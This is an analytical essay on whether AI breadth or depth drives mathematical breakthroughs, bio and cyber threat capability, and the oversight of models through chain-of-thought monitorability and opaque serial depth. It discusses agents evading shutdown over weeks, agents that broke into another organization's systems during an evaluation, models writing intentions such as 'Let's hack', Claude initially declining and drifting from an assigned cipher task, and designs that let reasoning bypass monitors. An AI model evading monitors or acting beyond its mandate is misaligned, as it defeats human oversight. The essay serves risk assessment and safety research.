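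The aftermath also resembles what Gowers described for the cap set problem, where a famous obstacle fell and mathematicians rushed to understand and simplify the method. But the idea may not have been as novel as that one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, recognized it as a variant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem. If he is right, the model applied a known idea in a setting where it hadn't worked before, which is closer to breadth than to inventing a new theory.

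### The Unique Games Conjecture: a new construction

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles whose rules each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. If this is true, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many practical optimization problems. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, with a version for Lean.

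Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is the best evidence from the autumn against the view that models only combine known techniques, because Moshkovitz knew the existing constructions well enough to recognize a new one.

This is still one expert's early judgement of the finished proof, which doesn't show how the model found it. The model could have reached a new construction through a long line of reasoning, or by trying thousands of variants and keeping the one that worked. The result also doesn't fit clearly on either side of Gowers's distinction. It is a theorem, but proofs that a problem is hard usually work by constructing a way to turn other hard problems into it, so the central task may have been to find an object.

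### The Riemann hypothesis: who contributed what

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with the generalized version for a large family of L-functions. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his announcement, which describes how they divided the work.

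The starting point was Stepanov's argument. It applies to a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there aren't many points of some kind, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 points. If each zero has multiplicity ten, meaning that it counts ten times, there are at most 100 points. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative, so this step was hard to transfer to the original hypothesis.

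Alpöge says he started them on combining two quite different ideas that were present in a simplified setting, and guided them to the right analogue of it. He says Claude then far outpaced him. His main example is a suggestion about theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would imitate one unit of multiplicity, and for a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. For primes up to a trillion, that means a million lifts. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

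On this account, the person supplied much of the direction and one of the central analogies, while the model did most of the long technical work, which is almost the reverse of the division of labour Tao described in March. Claude also seems to have contributed breadth, since Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the theory used in the later stages. Gowers's idea of pruning fits the account better than Tao's description does, because Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student and chose the setting to search. But if Claude suggested √X lifts, as Alpöge describes, such an unexpected idea looks a lot like the "nose" that Gowers found missing in August.

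This account is the recollection of one participant, Alpöge, who wrote it within days of the discovery and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. It also describes a collaboration, so we can't tell from it what Claude would have done alone. By contrast, the model that worked on the unit distance problem had no human guidance, and in Anthropic's August run on the zeros of the zeta function, an employee mostly offered encouragement.

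The work also built on earlier progress, which Tao's jumping machines did not do. Alpöge's timeline begins with a Stepanov-style argument that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November, so at least one of the intermediate results was an earlier AI result. It isn't clear how much of the partial progress Claude retained itself and how much Alpöge retained for it.

Tao said on the podcast in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Williams reports that Tao more recently guessed an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. It is still unsettled whether the proof used new mathematics or a new connection. According to Williams, the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. Of the three routes Grant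 Sanderson described in June, it seems to contain some of the "lightning bolt" and a great deal of hustle.

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because many people had named it in advance as a test, so nobody picked it afterwards from a long list of attempts. But this doesn't show how many approaches to the hypothesis failed. A full record would help, such as the list of attempted routes that Anthropic published for the zeta-zeros work, which marks many of them with verdicts like "no-go".

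### Checking the proof and listing its sources

Many people checked the Lean proof within days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also ran every file through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step is valid. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems rely on. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, adds that the checks covered whether the hypothesis is stated correctly in the code, a step where earlier formal proofs had sometimes gone wrong.

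The correctness of the proof is therefore much clearer than its ideas. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages, but it still derived the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove, relying on the Lean code for the rest. Until someone completes such a guide, nobody can give a specialist the central idea and see whether the rest follows easily.

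The guide also includes a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses, which could become the best available evidence of how broadly the proof drew on mathematics. If the papers in the census mostly cite one another, Claude and Alpöge worked within one well-connected area, however large. If the papers come from groups that other authors almost never cite together, the proof combined fields that are rarely combined. The census would still miss ideas that the model learned in training and reproduced without using a published theorem.

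### Why 17 million lines don't measure depth

We can't infer the serial depth of the Lean proof from its size alone, because the size includes steps that don't depend on one another. The 1.5 million definitions and lemmas could in principle form a single chain with a depth of 1.5 million, but if each one combined two earlier results and none was used twice, 21 levels would be enough.

Much of the length also turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, five days after the original, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The compact edition has about 76,000, which makes it more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it passed all the checks that Rubinstein ran, including those with six different kernels.

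The number of lines in a Lean proof is an unreliable count of its reasoning steps. One line can call an automatic procedure that carries out thousands of small deductions, while a trivial fact may take ten lines to spell out. The million theta lifts for primes up to a trillion don't imply a million steps of reasoning, because a single argument that works for any link in a chain can cover all of them, just as a proof by induction covers infinitely many cases.

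The longest chain of dependent lemmas would be a better measure. A program could find it by drawing an arrow from each lemma to every lemma that uses it, and then looking for the longest path to the final theorem. The published checks counted files and declarations, not paths. Anyone who did count them would have to deal with some complications:

- **The library.** Every Lean proof rests on basic facts about numbers and sets, which have long chains of their own. The count should begin where the new work begins.
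- **The size of a lemma.** Splitting each lemma into ten smaller ones could make the chain ten times longer without changing the argument. A fair comparison would use proofs written in a similar style, or count the steps inside the lemmas too.
- **Other proofs.** The longest chain in one proof shows that this much depth is enough. A different proof of the same theorem might need much less.

Comparing the two versions of the Riemann proof can address the last two. If the longest chain shrank about as much as the text, most of the chain was padding. If the chain hardly changed while the text became 200 times shorter, the argument probably needs many dependent steps, at least with this approach.

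Even a very long chain would show more about the proof than about the model's accuracy at each step, because Lean keeps errors from building up. Suppose a chain has 5,000 lemmas and a model proves each one correctly 90% of the time. Without checks, the model would almost never complete the chain without an error. If Lean rejects every failed proof and the model tries again, it needs about 5,600 attempts in total. To find out how long a chain the model could handle by itself, researchers would need to know the longest stretch it completed correctly between checks.

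## Which ability matters for dangerous capabilities

Lean made a proof of 17 million lines possible because it rejects bad steps before anything can build on them. Few harmful tasks come with such a checker. A model that proves famous theorems may therefore add little to a weapons project, while a weaker model may be dangerous in a field where checking is easy. Four questions help to predict what a harmful task demands:

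- **How many separate fields does it draw on?** This sets the demand for breadth.
- **How many dependent steps does it have?** This sets the demand for depth.
- **Can anyone check each step before starting the next?** The check may come from a program, a measurement or an expert.
- **How many tries does the task allow?** A failed try may cost a few cents, use up scarce material or alert the victim.

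### Thirty steps at 90% each

Suppose a task has 30 dependent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. By the compounding formula, the whole chain succeeds about 4% of the time without checks. If a check catches each failure immediately and the model can retry that step once, the step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 74% of the time.

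| **Conditions** | **Chance of finishing all 30 steps** |
|---|---|
| **90% accuracy, no checks** | 4% |
| **95% accuracy, no checks** | 21% |
| **90% accuracy, each step checked and retried once** | 74% |
| **90% accuracy, each step checked and retried twice** | 97% |

On this task, one retry per step helps far more than halving the model's error rate. If the model could check its work only at the end, it would need 31 complete attempts, or 930 steps, to reach the same 74%, compared with about 33 steps when it can check each step.

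Retries have limits, though. A model that gets each step right only half the time finishes the chain about once in 5,600 attempts, even with a check and one retry per step. And if the model fails a step because it doesn't know how to do it, the second try will probably fail too.

### Biology: 153 novices in a laboratory

Making a known biological weapon doesn't require a new idea, so it requires only moderate breadth. The open question is whether a model can get an inexperienced person through a long practical procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The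 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they could repeat a task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

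The models seem to have helped people start and make more progress, but not finish. Both groups could look up published knowledge, so the trial measured only what a model adds to a search engine. Both also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they mostly lacked manual skills that are easier to show than to describe. The models' knowledge was also unreliable. They often gave wrong details in the task that required the most design work, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to notice.

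Unlimited tries weren't enough for the participants to succeed either, probably because a novice can see from a failed result that something went wrong but not what. Beginners in a laboratory often can't identify which step to repeat, as the model can in the 30-step example.

The trial is weak evidence that models give no help. Its designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Models have also improved greatly since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The tasks were easier than completing a whole project, though, because participants did them separately and in a fully equipped laboratory.

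### Thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic calls the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

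Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace any of them. For example, in its assessment of Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

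The available evidence suggests that something other than breadth is the main obstacle to CB-2. If breadth were the main obstacle, we would expect the models to fail at combining fields, but *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos Preview, credits that model with significant "cross-domain synthesis capability". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* found that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on models failing to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Expert-level ideas may require breadth, but knowing which plan is worth pursuing and how far to trust one's own advice are different abilities.

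### Attacking a network

In cyber attacks, a model can carry out the steps itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. Its first large range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the skills involved, which include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. These skills are varied, but all belong to computer security.

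AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on both isolated skills and the full chain. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges that each test a specific skill, but completed the whole range in only three of ten attempts. On average it got through 22 of the 32 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results of a later round of tests. The last column shows the constant success rate per step that would produce each result:

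| **Range** | **Steps** | **Complete solutions** | **Implied success per step** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones, April** | 32 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| **The Last Ones, later round** | 32 | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| **Cooling Tower, later round** | 7 | 3 of 10 | 84.2% |

A small improvement per step was enough to double the number of complete solutions. But the seven steps of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, were as hard to complete as the 32 steps of The Last Ones had been in April. So the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty unless the steps are similar.

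On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

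Luck across runs can't explain 12 successes out of 12, because such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below 78%. The runs also show some breadth. According to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models formed hypotheses, tested them and "combined what they learned across systems". They drew on network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. These fields are closely related, but nobody told the models which ones to combine, and AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. We can't tell whether Astra beat Sol because it had better ideas or because it could keep a long investigation on track.

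Zero Energy also allowed many attempts. Its machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, so a failed experiment only used up time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own security features, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. A defender who noticed the tenth failed attempt and shut the attacker out would leave very few retries instead of a nearly unlimited number. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that realistic tests now probably need defenders of this kind. Their title contrasts with the biology trial, which makes sense because a novice with an AI agent doesn't have to carry out the steps by hand.

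### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview does each. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

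The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just offered selected organizations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws with Mythos Preview, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a greater ability to find flaws. The model found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

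This difference fits the four questions. Many copies of a model can inspect different parts of a program at the same time, so finding flaws depends heavily on how much searching they do. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* says this work has always been short of labour and predicts that AI will replace sparse sampling of the code with dense sampling. Building an exploit is more sequential, because each part has to create the conditions for the next. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the researchers at Anthropic write that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks. A working exploit also proves that the flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks helps explain why the model raised relatively few false alarms.

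OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability, called Critical, covers both kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold, partly because it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. However, the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category when the security company Irregular tested it on current software and hardware for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

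### HAWK: which ability broke it?

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found a faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

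HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had one within reach. Claude found it. The process had several parts:

1. A group of Claude agents reviewed the published research and ran calculations.
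2. Two agents looked into the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work.
3. They exchanged messages until they agreed, and Claude wrote a program to test the whole attack.

The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack combined little knowledge from distant fields. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, says that the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools that "were lying around". The useful ingredients came from one research area, as with the zeros of the zeta function. A specialist who knew the earlier theorem would probably have needed only the hint that the symmetry exists and is worth looking for.

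Search volume clearly helped, since a single agent might have stopped when the first one did. Anthropic also mentions substantial mathematical reasoning, so long reasoning may have mattered too, but nobody has published a comparison with many shorter attempts. The work is probably best described as a thorough search through known tools in one field, with enough sustained reasoning to develop the right idea once an agent found it.

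The search also had an excellent verifier. Anyone can run the program against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key within hours. Anthropic's second result that month was an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. That attack is far too slow to run, so it could not be tested this way. Mythos Preview found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

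### Automated AI research

A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of its own successors. This work draws on only a few closely related fields. Many steps depend on earlier results, and some can be checked quickly, such as by seeing whether the code runs or a score goes up. But testing whether a trick that helps a small model also helps a large one may require an expensive experiment, so the number of tries depends on the computing budget.

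If depth is the limiting ability, automation should arrive as models learn to handle longer projects. A research programme may take months, with each experiment building on the one before, whereas in November METR put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. On this view, models already know enough machine learning and mainly need to stay reliable for longer.

The case for research judgement starts from the same METR update, in which models did much worse at designing evaluations than at finishing long tasks. That suggests they lack some other ability, and Anthropic's AES project gives an example of what it might be. Claude at first declined to work on the problem because it thought an improvement was impossible. Later it looked for simple attacks and tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher contributed no cryptographic ideas but repeatedly told it to keep to the original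 target and look for something worth publishing. After three more days, Claude had the key idea. It had the technical ability from the beginning but relied on a person to decide what to attempt.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, which fits either explanation. Weak judgement seems the more likely one for now, because judgement is harder to practise on tasks with automatic checks. That may soon change, since newer models were already getting better at designing evaluations. Breadth, in the sense of linking distant fields, matters little in either explanation.

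### Acting alone for weeks

An AI system might also cause harm by pursuing a goal for weeks without supervision, either on someone's orders or against its developer's wishes. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* states that a cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months, and that a group of AI agents recently kept up an intrusion for several days across multiple security boundaries. OpenAI has described how agents running a cyber evaluation broke into another organization's systems.

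The argument for depth is strong here because some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose an agent can repair every ordinary error but has a 1% chance each day of being discovered and shut down. Its chance of lasting 30 days is 74%, and its chance of lasting 90 is 40%. Better error recovery doesn't raise those figures, because the agent can't recover from being shut down. A more ordinary reason, from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, is that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or deal with errors they caused themselves. However, models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend.

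The case that breadth matters is weaker. An agent acting alone might need skills in many fields, such as handling money, renting computers and persuading people as well as writing code, but it can use those skills one at a time. Judgement matters more, because an agent that misreads how suspicious its behaviour looks will be stopped early.

### Comparing the domains

The entries in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

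| **Task** | **Separate fields** | **Dependent steps** | **Checks on each step** | **Tries** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Making a known biological weapon** | Several, already connected | Many, partly manual | Slow and hard to interpret | Few |
| **Developing a novel one** | Several, some rarely combined | Many | Slow, sometimes none | Few |
| **Finding software flaws** | One | Few | Good if the model can build an exploit | Very many |
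| **Breaking into a network** | A few neighbouring ones | Dozens | Mostly immediate | Many without defenders, few with them |
| **Attacking a cipher** | One or two | Varies | Excellent if the attack runs, otherwise slow | Many |
| **AI research** | A few neighbouring ones | Many | Good for code, poor for research direction | As many as the computing budget allows |
| **Acting alone for weeks** | Many, used separately | Very many | Mixed | One, if discovery ends the attempt |

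Novel weapons give the best argument that breadth matters more. A group with money can get more time, equipment and attempts, and tools can help it carry out a long procedure, but none of these supplies an idea that only a handful of specialists could have. A group that needs several such specialists also has to recruit them, and each may refuse or report the plan. A model that combined their knowledge would remove that obstacle. It might also piece together information that its developer had removed from the training data, which is the concern behind the hidden-city experiments of Treutlein and colleagues. The argument is weaker because public assessments haven't found this danger. Models have long proposed plenty of connections, but the assessments find that they lack the judgement to choose among them.

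More evidence points to depth than to breadth. Most known ways of causing serious harm use methods that somebody has already worked out, so the hard part is completing them. In April, Mythos Preview had most of the individual skills needed for The Last Ones but usually failed to finish it. But part of this evidence reflects the evaluators' choice of test. Cyber ranges consist of long chains of familiar techniques, so they reveal limits on depth. A test that required one obscure connection and three easy steps would make breadth look more important.

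A third view is that checkable feedback matters more than either ability. Feedback explains the order of progress across domains better than breadth or depth does. Models have improved fastest at attacking software, where running a step shows within seconds whether it worked. In biology, where results take days and are hard to interpret, the only large trial found little benefit. Feedback also helps during training, because reinforcement learning needs answers that it can score. The trained model then gets the same kind of feedback when it works on a task.

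Zero Energy shows the limits of this view. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network with the same immediate feedback as the two Astra models, and failed every time. Feedback strengthens an ability a model already has. In the 30-step example, one retry per step is enough for a model with 90% accuracy but not for one with 50%. The biology comparison is also imperfect, because the trial used much older models and people had to do the manual work.

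Even so, a risk assessment should give checks at least as much attention as the model's abilities, because checks can change while the model stays the same. Better laboratory automation, an accurate simulation or a copy of the victim's network to practise on could each turn a task with one blind attempt into one with many informed attempts. A test of the model alone from before such a tool existed would then underestimate the danger.

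## What each ability means for human oversight

Checks on each step help a model finish a long task. If people can see the steps, the checks can also help them notice when the model is doing something it shouldn't. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well we can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought is especially useful evidence because it can show why a model acts as well as what it does. But it records long chains of reasoning much more reliably than it records how a model combines distant knowledge.

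### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the main argument:

1. Within a forward pass, results move up through the layers and across to later positions in the text, but never back down.
2. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can hold must therefore pass through written tokens, which the next pass reads at its first layer.
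3. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning.
4. Models learn language from human text, so they tend to use words in their chain of thought with their ordinary meanings.
5. Someone who reads the chain of thought should therefore be able to see at least part of the planning.

The second step is a fact about transformers, but the third and fourth are empirical claims that could stop being true. Korbak and colleagues also say that a model's need to reason in text guarantees only that the text contains some information the model uses. People may not understand that information, and the text may leave out other reasoning that matters.

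Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model that can't finish a 60-step calculation internally has to write something down. A model asked for the capital of France may write a sentence of reasoning out of habit, which different training could remove. Models have often stated bad intentions openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", but Korbak and colleagues can't tell how often the model needed to write its reasoning and how often it did so out of habit. If a harmful act needs no written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe.

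Oversight also depends on how a model is trained. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer, so the model has no direct incentive to make its chain of thought look good. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look good. This protection is weakening because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

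### Opaque serial depth

Counting a model's layers gives a rough measure of how long a calculation it can do before it has to write something, but it isn't always clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead, since it depends only on what the model computes, not on how engineers divide it into layers.

Their circuits work with ordinary numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number, and each gate counts as one level. If a network has S parameters, its depth is

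the smallest value of (longest path through C), over all circuits C that compute the same function and have a size polynomial in S

The size limit rules out giant lookup tables. The *opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between points that someone has marked as readable, such as the prompt and every written token. Writing a token therefore resets the count.

Nobody can search through every possible circuit, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

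1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 levels.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 level), adds the products in pairs (2 levels) and applies a function (1 level), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same procedure for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text, gives:

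| **Model** | **Upper bound** | **At the longest text the model accepts** |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 1B** | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Ordinary scaling makes models deeper, but slowly. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20 levels to the largest model.

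These levels are additions and multiplications, not steps of reasoning, and a single layer uses well over a hundred of them, so a bound of 11,662 doesn't mean that Gemma can make 11,662 inferences without writing any down. The number is useful mainly for comparing designs.

One such comparison is with mixture-of-experts models, which split parts of each layer into many smaller blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the bound but overestimates it by a bit under 30%. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense models.

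The comparison isn't controlled. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers, against 48 for Gemma, and the calculation assumed a text of only 512 tokens. The short text hardly matters, since by the formula in the table, using 512 tokens would lower Gemma's bound by 128. The number of layers matters more, because scaling Gemma's automatic figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, which removes more than half the gap. The conclusion is still plausible, because experts sit side by side and add parameters without adding depth.

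### What recurrent designs change

A recurrent design feeds a model's internal results back into the model without turning them into words. The table shows how the opaque depth then grows with the number of layers (L), the number of tokens (T) and the layer width (D), ignoring constant factors.

| **Design** | **What it carries forward unread** | **Growth of opaque depth** |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary transformer** | Nothing beyond one forward pass | L × (log T + log D) |
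| **Recurrent network** | A hidden state, from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| **Latent chain of thought** | Its internal state, for R rounds, in place of written words | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| **Opaque memory** | Stored internal states that it can reread and update | No limit in these terms |

If Gemma 3 27B did 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. The argument that hard tasks require a model to write out its reasoning would then fail for nearly every task.

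Looped transformers fall between these extremes. They run the text through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Looping through a whole model k times multiplies its depth by k, but a 60-layer model that loops twice is no deeper than an ordinary 120-layer model. People need to know the number of repetitions and the size of the block to judge whether a loop is a concern.

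This became a public dispute when The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could take the technique much further. Astra's depth appears to be within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the worry about precedent is the stronger one.

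### A version that companies could disclose

Outsiders have had to estimate Astra's depth from indirect evidence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a more exact version of the measure that companies could report. The main difficulty in the original is deciding which points in a computation are readable. Redwood's rule counts a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

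- The model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code.
- The developer hasn't added new symbols that have no human meaning.
- The developer hasn't retrained the model to use the text as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own internal states.

For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

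A company can work out this number before it trains a model, when a warning would be most useful. But the measure doesn't reflect how training changes the text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's measured depth would stay the same. The measure can also be too high. Redwood Research considers the large figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in the definition, because it comes from operations that are very sequential but involve hardly any computation.

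In September 2026, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asked companies to publish these depths regularly, with outside verification. The reports would cover products and internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The verifiers wouldn't need to see the designs, because interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false statements could be enough. Companies would also let outside experts test how readable their models' reasoning is, and would publish a policy on how they trade off readability against performance. A single depth figure reveals little about how a model works, so the request to publish depths seems easy to grant. The tests would still be needed, because depth limits what a model could do without readable reasoning but doesn't show what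 it actually does.

### How much models can do without writing

The direct way to test this is to make models answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, did this with easy mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on problems that take people about 3.5 minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve at this rate was doubling about every nine months. The human times are uncertain because they are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical competitor in a school mathematics contest would need.

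On that trend, the best models of September 2026 would have reached seven or eight minutes. Astra's estimated 15 to 40 minutes is two to five times as long. The two estimates use different tasks, so the jump could be smaller or larger, but other evidence also suggests a jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, and cites AISI tests suggesting that the time horizon for such tasks may have risen about tenfold.

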